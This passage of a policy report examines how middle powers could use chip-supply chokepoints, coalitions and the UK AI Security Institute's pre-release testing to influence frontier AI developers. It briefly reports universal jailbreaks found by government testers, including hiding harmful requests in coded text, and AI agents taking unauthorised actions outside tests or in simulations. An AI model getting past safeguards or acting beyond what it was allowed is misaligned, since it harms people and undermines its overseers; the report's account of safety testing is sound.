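Japanese companies make about 90% of the photoresist for the most advanced chips, and Tokyo Electron has a similar share of the machines that apply it. Photoresist is easier to replace than a lithography machine, but a chipmaker has to test a new one for months before using it in production. Japan has used this position once, in July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour. It tightened export licensing for photoresist and two other chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, officially for security reasons.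 The Korean factories kept running, partly by buying photoresist from a plant in Belgium and finding other sources of hydrogen fluoride. Japan lifted the controls in 2023, and a change of government in Seoul probably did more to settle the dispute than any shortage.

South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung sold about four-fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025. The American company Micron sold nearly all the rest, so the United States could replace only part of the Korean supply with its own. Taiwan's TSMC makes roughly 90% of the most advanced processors. It has also started producing them in Arizona, where its first factory took about four and a half years to go from announcement to mass production.

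| Supply | Main suppliers | Approximate share | Rough time to replace them | American hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, with Zeiss mirrors | 100% | A decade | American light sources and patents |
| Immersion machines | ASML | 90% | Several years | American parts |
| Advanced photoresist | JSR, Shin-Etsu and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | 90% | One to three years | Mostly trade and defence ties |
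| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung | 80% | Two to four years | US export rules, and Micron as a rival |
| Advanced processors | TSMC | 90% | Four years or more | American machines and software, and factories in Arizona |

### What American law can block

Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government can restrict goods that foreign companies make with American technology or software. ASML's EUV machines easily qualify because their light source comes from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, and ASML makes the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Tokyo Electron's machines also rely on American technology, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The US government could fine a company that defied the rule, cut it off from American technology or seize its assets.

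In 2020 the United States used a version of this rule to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. In December 2024 it used another version to restrict South Korean sales of high-bandwidth memory to China.

The rule lets the United States forbid a sale, but it doesn't let it order a Dutch company to deliver a machine. If the Netherlands refused to supply the factories that make Nvidia's chips, the United States would have to retaliate in another way. It could withhold Cymer's light sources, but then ASML could not build EUV machines for anyone.

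A Dutch embargo would also work slowly. ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year, according to Dylan. If the world's factories had 300 machines and planned to add 70, losing a year's deliveries would leave them with 19% fewer than planned. AI chips already in data centres would keep working. ASML could do more damage by refusing to service its machines, since the immersion models need specialist maintenance about every six months. Cutting off memory or photoresist would work faster still, because chip factories use both continuously and photoresist spoils too soon to stockpile for long.

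### When a threat gives leverage

Dylan proposes three conditions for leverage over a leading power. The leading power must have no easy substitute for the supply, it must lose more from a cutoff than the supplier's country does, and the supplier's country must be able to withstand retaliation long enough. The leading power must also believe the threat. A government that has always avoided such losses will struggle to convince anyone that it would now accept them.

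The pressure needed depends on what is being demanded. Suppose an embargo costs the target $10 billion a month and a substitute takes 30 months to develop. Holding out until the substitute is ready would cost $300 billion. The target would do better to accept a demand that costs it $50 billion than to hold out, but it would not do better to abandon a race for superintelligence that it values at $1 trillion.

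Dylan's comparison of the two sides' losses is only part of the calculation, because it also matters how much the concession is worth to the country imposing the embargo. Suppose that country loses $8 billion a month, $3 billion in exports and $5 billion to retaliation, or $240 billion over 30 months. If the concession is worth $50 billion to it, it should start the embargo only if it expects the target to give in within about six months. But if it believes its survival is at stake, it might accept larger losses than its opponent and still win.

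### The Dutch export licences

Dylan tested the theory on negotiations between the United States and the Netherlands from 2022 to 2024. Washington wanted the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling immersion machines to China. The interviews suggest that the Dutch would not have acted when they did without American pressure.

The Netherlands seemed at first to have some influence. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and the official in charge of export controls called this a "down payment". The US and Dutch governments made an unpublished agreement in January 2023, and that June the Dutch introduced licences for the most advanced immersion machines, but they let ASML keep shipping some of them until January 2024. China's share of ASML's immersion sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023.

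Dylan's interviewees gave a less flattering explanation. They said the delay before the licences took effect was part of the agreement, but American officials complained once they learned how many machines ASML was shipping. The Netherlands then revoked licences for two models. In October 2023 the United States also extended its controls to less advanced Dutch machines, and the Netherlands adopted matching controls eleven months later.

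None of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back from using the foreign direct product rule. They held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, although some also worried that foreign companies would design American parts out of their products. But they may be reluctant to admit that a small ally influenced them. And because the case involved an American demand on the Netherlands, it can't show how Washington would have reacted to a serious Dutch threat to withhold machines from factories that supply American companies.

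American policymakers have since become less patient. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American controls on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment in China. After that, the US government would apply its own rules to their companies. The Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China.

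On 8 December congressional leaders put the bill's text into both drafts of the annual defence bill, according to *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026). Sjoerdsma flew to Washington the next day to lobby against it. If it passes, the Dutch plan to discuss countermeasures with the EU and ask Washington not to enforce it, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026). The Dutch have not publicly threatened to withhold ASML's machines. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that in June the Netherlands even joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on AI supply chains, while its minister was in Washington to oppose the bill.

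### The Nexperia dispute

Simple products can also be chokepoints. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes basic chips that cost a few cents each and that carmakers use by the hundred. It makes many of them in Europe but in 2025 sent about 70% to China for packaging.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government invoked a 1952 law that let it block Nexperia's major decisions, because it feared the company's technology and production would move to China. Within days, China banned exports of the chips Nexperia packaged there. Carmakers had small stocks and could not quickly approve replacements, and Honda cut production in North America. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, after China had begun to allow some exports again. Presidents Trump and Xi had also agreed a wider trade truce, so Chinese pressure on the Netherlands was not the only cause of the suspension.

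China's threat met the conditions for leverage. Carmakers had no quick substitute, China lost little by stopping the exports, and it had already shown that it would stop them. Hosting ASML, whose machines China badly wants, did not protect the Netherlands. The Dutch had already restricted exports of the best machines under American pressure, so they had less left to threaten to withhold.

Both companies have continued to suffer losses. In September 2026 a Chinese court froze 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) in assets belonging to Nexperia and another Dutch company, according to China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026). In November Nexperia sued its owner, Wingtech, for $2 billion, alleging that Wingtech had built a competing supply chain in China, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026). An Amsterdam court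 then placed new restrictions on Wingtech, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). If the allegation is true, the dispute has already given China a substitute for part of Nexperia's production.

### Execution drugs

The EU once withheld a product because it objected to how American states used it. In December 2011 it began requiring export licences for sodium thiopental and similar anaesthetics, so that European companies would not supply them for executions. Britain had already stopped such exports. The only American manufacturer of thiopental had given up making the drug in January 2011, after Italy, where the company planned to produce it, demanded assurances that prisons would not get it.

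The policy cost Europe almost nothing, and the US government did not retaliate. But the states found substitutes, and many switched to pentobarbital. When its Danish manufacturer stopped supplying prisons, some states bought the drug from compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines to order. Others used a sedative called midazolam. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in 2025.

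The drug shortages did delay some executions. Ohio has not executed anyone since 2018, and its governor has blamed the difficulty of obtaining drugs. Executions across the United States fell from 46 in 2010 to 11 in 2021, though courts were also passing fewer death sentences and the pandemic caused delays. They rose to 47 in 2025. States determined to execute people eventually found a way, but the shortages gave states with doubts a reason to wait. An embargo on chipmaking supplies might likewise have more influence on a government already worried about superintelligence.

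### A coalition to stop superintelligence

The AI safety company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI have proposed that middle powers act together under a binding agreement. Neither organization assumes that the United States or China would join at first.

The proposal builds on *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier paper from the same project, which predicts that an unrestrained race to superintelligence would end in one of three ways: one country gains decisive power over all the others, humans lose control of AI, or a rival starts a major war to stop the leader. A middle power could ally with the United States or China and hope for good treatment afterwards, a strategy the paper calls "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, its protector would have to win the race, keep control of its AI, avoid a major war and then respect its ally's independence. A government that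 accepts this forecast has much less to lose by resisting.

Members of the coalition would first accept inspections and limits on their own AI development. They could adopt rules like those in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which restricts some research as well as large training runs. They would also control exports of AI-related hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent, since it bars members from trading certain dangerous chemicals with non-members.

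If a non-member pursued more dangerous AI research, the penalties would rise in steps:

- tighter export controls;
- sanctions on selected targets;
- broad trade embargoes;
- complete economic isolation.

Coalition members would agree in advance which research triggers which penalty and would impose the penalties together. A government outside the coalition would then know what to expect and would find it harder to punish one member for a joint decision.

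The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, governments could show they were willing to take part without taking on its burdens or provoking a superpower. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia together have about 30% of world GDP but less than 10% of its population. To reach the population threshold, they would need India, or several countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. A coalition of India, Indonesia, Brazil, Mexico, Britain, Canada, Australia, France, Italy and Spain could also meet both thresholds, but it would host none of the main chip suppliers, so it would have a large market but no control over a chokepoint in chipmaking.

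According to the proposal, membership would become more attractive as the coalition grew, because outsiders would lose more trade. By this reasoning, the United States and China might eventually each gain an advantage over the other by joining, and whichever stayed out longer would risk isolation. If China joined, for instance, the United States would face a coalition that included both its chip suppliers and the world's largest manufacturer.

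A broad coalition would also solve some of the problems that the Netherlands faced alone. If Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined too, the United States would have to replace lithography machines, photoresist, memory and processors at the same time. Each member would bear only part of the retaliation. Because the coalition would make the same demand of both superpowers, each could give up the race without letting the other win, which would make it much easier to agree.

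### Defection, cost and war

Leicht calls the proposal "admirably honest" about what stopping the superpowers would require, but thinks governments would never accept it. Leicht argues that it offers no way to back down and that any member would gain by leaving. A defector could sell at higher prices while other members withheld their supplies. The United States could also offer one country lower tariffs or better protection if it left.

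Supporters reply that the agreement could heavily penalize members for leaving, and that governments would be hard to bribe if they thought superintelligence might kill everyone or leave them under permanent foreign rule. The coalition would therefore depend on its members sharing these fears, which few governments have expressed.

Washington is also organising the same countries. Its Pax Silica initiative has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU, according to Brookings. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft US State Department letter warning signatories against joining "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. The warning seems to be aimed mainly at a Chinese organisation, and the letter may never have been sent, but its wording would also cover a coalition of middle powers.

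The cost could be ruinous. Chips made up about a quarter of South Korea's exports in 2025, and the United States buys about a fifth of the EU's exports of goods. Brookings expects that even a much more modest alliance might lead Washington to threaten to restrict advanced processors, tighten the terms of cloud services, impose tariffs on semiconductors or use its security relationships. Many of the countries involved rely on the United States for defence, as in the dispute over digital rules. A coalition could spread these losses among its members, but a full embargo would make them much larger.

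The coalition would also have more power over the United States than over China. American developers depend on TSMC, whereas China has spent years building its own supply chain under foreign restrictions. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion machines suitable for advanced chips in 2024. Chinese factories can use such machines to make AI chips by printing the same layer several times, though this costs more and ruins many of the chips. China still has only 1–2% of the chipmaking capacity of the American-led supply chain, but an embargo might persuade China that it could catch up with the United States by staying out.

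If American or Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was close, they might accept enormous losses to get it first. The proposal acknowledges that complete economic isolation might then fail. Some of its supporters hope that economic measures would at least slow the race and give middle powers time to build up a military deterrent.

The proposal also claims a right to use force. It treats the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would let members act in self-defence before anyone had built a superintelligence. A related draft treaty, *Article XII* from If Anyone Builds It, makes a similar claim under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers extend the right to attacks that are about to happen, but a training run is far from what "attack" usually means.

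A strike on a data centre in the United States or China could start a war with a nuclear power. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* itself predicts that an attempt to destroy a leading country's AI programme by force would lead to a highly destructive war. The members might never carry out such a threat, but it would not deter anyone unless others believed they would.

Any agreement would also need reliable inspections. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) examines whether outsiders could verify a ban on superintelligence and whether governments would accept the necessary monitoring. Inspections inside the coalition would not be enough, because the most advanced developers would be in countries that had not joined.

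### Supplies in exchange for access

The research group Forethought makes a milder proposal. It advises middle powers to keep supplying the United States with chips and equipment in return for access to frontier AI, on the same commercial terms as American companies and on comparable terms for their armed forces. If the United States refused, Forethought says, middle powers should be prepared to sell to China instead. It admits that this threat is far outside mainstream politics today.

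Chatham House likewise recommends that countries specialising in part of the supply chain negotiate long-term access to models or computing power in return for what they supply. It suggests they negotiate directly with the developers, who already want foreign customers.

A demand for access to American models is easier to grant than a demand to end the AI race. American developers would earn more by selling abroad, so in ordinary times a modest threat might be enough. Access to the most dangerous models would be harder to secure, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models suggests.

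The threat to sell to China is also weaker than it looks, because US law already gives Washington a way to block such sales. Middle powers could more plausibly threaten to stop deliveries to everyone, but then they would lose their income from both superpowers. Brookings opposes using chipmaking supplies as pressure, because doing so would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It would rather they made their importance to American companies more visible, to give Washington a reason for restraint.

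Access would not give middle powers any say in how developers train their models. Forethought thinks they could use the same bargaining power to demand a slowdown, or a superintelligence that refuses to attack other countries. Either demand would require the United States to give up much more than access. Other countries would also struggle to verify that the United States could never retrain or replace the AI. Forethought urges middle powers to make such demands early, because they will lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead. Until then, the chips they supplied in exchange for access would help the United States extend its lead.

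## What the UK gains from hosting and testing

Britain has a smaller market than the EU and no binding law on frontier models. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and a British government institute tests many of the most capable models before their public release. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), describes the country's international leverage as limited because Britain has neither America's direct influence over the industry nor the EU's power to shape markets.

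### Research in London

DeepMind started in London in 2010, but Google bought it in 2014, so Google's parent company, Alphabet, decides what DeepMind works on and where. British ministers gained the power to block takeovers of AI companies on national security grounds only in 2022.

Britain lost its vote on EU laws when it left the EU, but because it also left the single market, it can write its own AI rules. The EU's AI Act still applies to the Gemini models that DeepMind's London researchers help to build, because Google sells them in the EU. British ministers have no part in enforcing the Act.

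Parliament could regulate AI research in London strictly. Since the early 1990s, anyone doing research on human embryos in Britain has needed a licence, and growing an embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days is a crime. A similar AI law could require a licence for large training runs, let inspectors into laboratories, or make developers report how they use unreleased models. Lawyers dispute how far the EU's AI Act covers internal use, but a British law could cover it explicitly for any work done in London.

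British law can also apply to conduct abroad. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company that does part of its business in Britain is liable if it fails to prevent bribery on its behalf anywhere in the world. Airbus, headquartered in France, agreed in 2020 to pay Britain about €991 million over bribery in several other countries. A duty to prevent catastrophic harm could bind Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic in the same way, wherever they train their models. But Britain had the cooperation of French and American authorities in the Airbus case, and the American government would probably oppose a British case against an American AI developer.

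Rules that applied only to research in London would be easier to enforce, but Alphabet could avoid them by moving the work. Britain has so few AI chips that licensing data centres would miss most of Google's training, so the law would have to apply to the people in London who design and direct that training. DeepMind also has researchers in California, New York, Zurich and Paris. Its chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, moved from London to California in 2025 when Google gave him a company-wide role.

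Moving the whole laboratory would be much harder. Many researchers would not want to leave, and OpenAI and Anthropic have London offices that could hire them. Alphabet would therefore probably put up with inspections and reporting duties. But if a rule threatened to delay its main model, the company could move that project to California and leave the rest in London. Britain would then lose control over the work it most wanted to regulate.

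The US government could also cut off British researchers' access to US companies' models. Its June 2026 order on Anthropic's models applied even to the company's foreign employees, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. A similar order on Google's models could stop DeepMind's British staff from using models they helped build.

### How the AI Security Institute works

The UK government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its technical team had just over 30 researchers in May 2024, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*. AISI now has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year,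 which is roughly a sixth of AISI's. The EU's unit for the most capable models is also much smaller than AISI.

No law requires developers to give AISI access to their models. Several companies have signed non-binding agreements with the government that let AISI's staff use new models before release. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

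Some developers also give AISI versions of their models without the usual safeguards. Testing these shows what a model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. AISI still needs to test the ordinary version to see what the model refuses to do and judge how much depends on the safeguards.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can hack computer systems, help with chemical or biological weapons, or act on their own for long periods. One hacking test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. In a statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) reported that the length of hacking tasks models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, which is about a fivefold increase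 each year.

AISI also tries to break the safeguards. Its testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets a model to answer nearly any forbidden request in a field, such as questions about making a biological weapon. When they find one, they tell the developer, which decides what to do. AISI cannot order a fix or delay a release. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the national testing bodies in their sample had the power to act on what they discovered.

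The tests can themselves be dangerous. In July 2026, some AI agents that AISI was testing took unauthorised actions outside the test. Narayan told Parliament that AISI stopped the work, investigated, and restricted its test systems' internet access.

### What its findings have changed

Developers have fixed faults that AISI found. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each described how British and American government testers had helped strengthen their safeguards, as Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI changed its software and filters in response to some of them. The government testers also got past Anthropic's filters by hiding harmful requests in coded text, among other methods. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic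 to redesign part of its safeguards instead of just patching the fault.

In April 2026, AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for hacking requests in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

Safeguards have improved more generally. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The *Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart. Experts took ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one, about 40 times as long. AISI had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. AISI may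 have contributed to the improvement, but developers had their own reasons to strengthen their safeguards, so it's impossible to tell from these figures how much AISI contributed.

These fixes probably protected people outside Britain too. A developer that learns of a jailbreak before release has little reason to fix it only in the British version, since criminals could use the others. AISI may therefore have had more effect on products worldwide than many binding European rules, which companies often followed only in Europe.

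But developers made these changes because they wanted to. AISI helps most when a developer would fix a fault but doesn't know about it. It has much less influence over a developer that knows about a danger and wants to release the model anyway. None of the fixes above delayed a release or changed how a developer trained its main model.

Britain also gains from testing even when the developer changes nothing, because it learns what attackers may soon be able to do. The government has committed £115 million to AI biosecurity and a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that the government has also used frontier models to find more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in its own systems. This is close to what Leicht recommends for middle powers, and it requires no power over the developers.

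### Late and refused access

AISI's access to models has been unreliable since the start. By February 2024 it had begun testing models before their release, but Politico reported that April that most of the leading developers had not yet let it do so. DeepMind has its head office in London, but Google still released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 before sharing it with AISI. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its safety commitments.

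The most serious interruption came in September 2026. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The decision raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

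On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. One official explained that "they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House also wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

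AISI can still test a model after its release, but by then attackers may be using it too. The developer also has less reason to supply an unprotected version or wait for the results.

The Trump administration dropped its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan had lobbied for the change. Britain recovered its access within about a month, but only because Washington agreed. Stan reports that when Narayan was asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

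### The promised bill

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. After Labour won, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws, repeated the aim but listed no AI bill. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the government then told a committee of MPs that it would soon consult on binding rules and would put AISI on a statutory footing, meaning an act of Parliament would define its role.

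In February 2025 the Guardian, citing unnamed Labour sources, reported that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align Britain with the new Trump administration and feared that regulation would make the country less attractive to AI companies. That June the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year, because the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. The House of Lords had been fighting the government over the use of creative works to train AI.

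Washington was therefore only one reason for the delay. The government was also courting American investment, and in September 2025 American technology companies pledged £31 billion during Trump's state visit. A bill that annoyed them could have cost Britain investment even without a threat from the White House.

The incidents of summer 2026 revived the subject. The committee chair, Chi Onwurah, asked in a September letter to Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing law "patchy and confused" and objected that developers could pass their liability on to the businesses using their systems.

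The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has given Narayan a seat at the cabinet table. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but stressed that he would not rely on law alone. Ministers could not agree how far the rules should go or which risks to address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

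The government has a cybersecurity bill that would make hospitals, energy companies and other critical services manage threats, including those involving AI. It would regulate the organisations that need protection but would not require frontier developers to have their models tested.

Britain still had no legal framework for frontier AI safety in November, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee of MPs identified ten gaps, including the lack of powers to demand access to models, require incident reports or stop a release. It also wants controls on training and internal use, and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It acknowledges that most leading developers are headquartered outside Britain's jurisdiction.

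### Should access be compulsory?

Supporters of the voluntary system argue that developers show AISI more because it can't punish them. A developer can share an unfinished safeguard with AISI's testers without giving a regulator evidence for a fine. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* supports a narrow law on frontier safety but opposes making AISI the regulator, because that would threaten AISI's status as a trusted, independent technical body. ControlAI wants AISI to become the regulator, with authority to enforce safety standards.

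The voluntary system gave Britain knowledge that the EU's legal powers had not yet produced. AISI was testing unreleased models more than two years before the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. It also hired specialists early, many of them from AI companies, whom a new regulator would struggle to recruit quickly.

An institute that depends on goodwill, however, has a reason to avoid offending developers. The AI Security Institute still reported on 28 September 2026, while the White House's request was in force, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Outsiders can't tell whether the institute has softened or withheld other findings.

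Developers also decide who else sees their evidence. Anthropic let METR study how far AI was speeding up its own research, but on 4 December it refused to give MPs METR's full report. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) explained that the withheld passages could help competitors, and accepted that withholding them made METR's work harder to check. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

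Britain could make access to models compulsory without turning AISI into a regulator. Britain's air accident investigators can demand evidence by law to help prevent future accidents, while a separate authority regulates airlines. AISI could likewise have a right to test models while another body decided whether to restrict them. Developers might still share less than they do now if that body could use AISI's findings against them. Ritchie and colleagues also favour a new regulator for the most advanced AI development, with flexible rules based on general principles.

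A legal right of access would have helped only partly in September. If Britain had made sales conditional on early testing, its law would have conflicted with the White House's request, but Anthropic and OpenAI could have satisfied both by launching late in Britain. In the earlier example, delaying a new model by two months worldwide cost a developer 4.2% of a year's sales. If Britain provided 4% of those sales, delaying only the British launch would cost the developer less than 0.2% of its annual sales.

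A legal right would be more useful against a developer that simply preferred not to cooperate, especially Google DeepMind, whose London staff could give testers access in Britain. It would also stop developers from quietly dropping the tests when competition intensified. Britain would still need the power to restrict releases if it wanted to act on a finding that the developer rejected, and even that power would apply only to releases in Britain.

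## Do other governments copy the rules?

A government with little AI development could still influence developers if other governments copied its rules. If California or China copied an EU rule, the rule would bind frontier developers where they train and use their models, and the EU would not have to enforce it. This kind of copying is called the de jure Brussels Effect. Greenleaf notes in *EU AI Act* that EU rules can also spread through international agreements and technical standards.

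Both California and China have borrowed from EU technology law before. California passed a privacy law in June 2018, a month after the GDPR took effect, and voters added a right to correct personal data and a dedicated regulator in 2020. China's 2021 privacy law resembles the GDPR more closely. It covers foreign companies that serve people in China and allows fines of up to 5% of a company's turnover. But a government that copies a law can leave out the parts it finds inconvenient, and China's version did little to limit the state's own access to data.

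### The EU Code and two American state laws

California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate many of the same companies as the EU's Code of Practice. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The main duties in both laws apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The EU has a lower compute threshold and no revenue test.

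| Duty | EU (AI Act and Code) | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Send it to the AI Office, and publish a summary if this helps to reduce risks | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Report on a new model | Send the AI Office test results and reasons for accepting the risks | Publish a summary of the risk assessment | Similar to California |
| Outside evaluators | Use them, with some exceptions | Disclose how far they took part | Similar to California |
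| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for people who report breaches of the Act | Protection for safety staff, and an anonymous internal channel | General employment law only |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

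California relies on the public to hold developers to account, whereas the EU relies mainly on a regulator. In California, anyone can read a developer's safety framework and complain if the developer ignores it. The EU's AI Office sees more detail, including test results that a developer would not want to publish, but the public may learn little.

The EU also demands more than disclosure, since the AI Act requires developers to evaluate systemic-risk models and reduce the risks. California requires a developer to write a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, so a company can comply with a weak framework. The Code lets companies set their own risk limits too, but the Commission can find a company's measures inadequate and request better ones.

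California also requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

California and the Code define reportable incidents differently, and the difference matters for cases like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. In California, most reportable incidents involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it there only if its models had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

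Leicht doubts that the EU's disclosure duties add enough to California's Senate Bill 53 to justify the effort. He is mostly right about disclosure, since the published documents overlap heavily. But the EU also adds a duty to evaluate, a regulator that can inspect a model, and much larger fines. For a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. These powers matter only if the Commission uses them, and Leicht also doubts that it will.

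The EU's rules also provide some insurance against changes in American law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. If an American court struck down Senate Bill 53, the AI Act would still be in force.

### Did California borrow from Brussels?

The order of events suggests that California did not get its main ideas from the Code. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, an earlier bill that would have made developers write safety protocols for their most powerful models. The EU published the first draft of the Code nine months later. If either side copied the other on this point, the EU more likely copied California.

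Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047 and asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener began Senate Bill 53 as a narrower measure on whistleblowers and public computing, then added the safety frameworks and reports in July 2025, the same week the EU published the final Code. Drafts of the Code had been public for months, so they may have influenced details, but Wiener credited the governor's experts for the additions. The law's preamble also cites the experts and notes that leading developers had already published safety frameworks.

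The Code and Senate Bill 53 may resemble each other because both drew on what companies were already doing. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023. In May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies promised to publish their own. Neither host could have forced an American developer to do this, but together they helped turn a few companies' practice into a general expectation. This is better evidence of influence by governments that host little AI development than the similarity between the two texts.

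California's influence on New York is much clearer. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she said that it "builds on California's recently adopted framework". The version legislators had passed in June was stricter. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Hochul got the legislature to agree to remove the ban and bring the law closer to California's.

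### What twenty jurisdictions have written

Governments outside the United States and China have more reason to copy the EU, because they face the same problem of regulating models built elsewhere. In their August 2026 mapping, Schwab and colleagues tested how far these governments have copied it. The sample is the EU and nineteen countries, from France and Japan to Kenya and Peru.

Five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, official guidance, strategies and bills between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or if its provisions addressed risks specific to such models. They recorded every provision on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. If they completed a search and found nothing in one of these areas, they recorded the absence as a finding. Language models helped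 extract much of the text. The researchers checked each entry against the original, and outside experts reviewed the results for each country.

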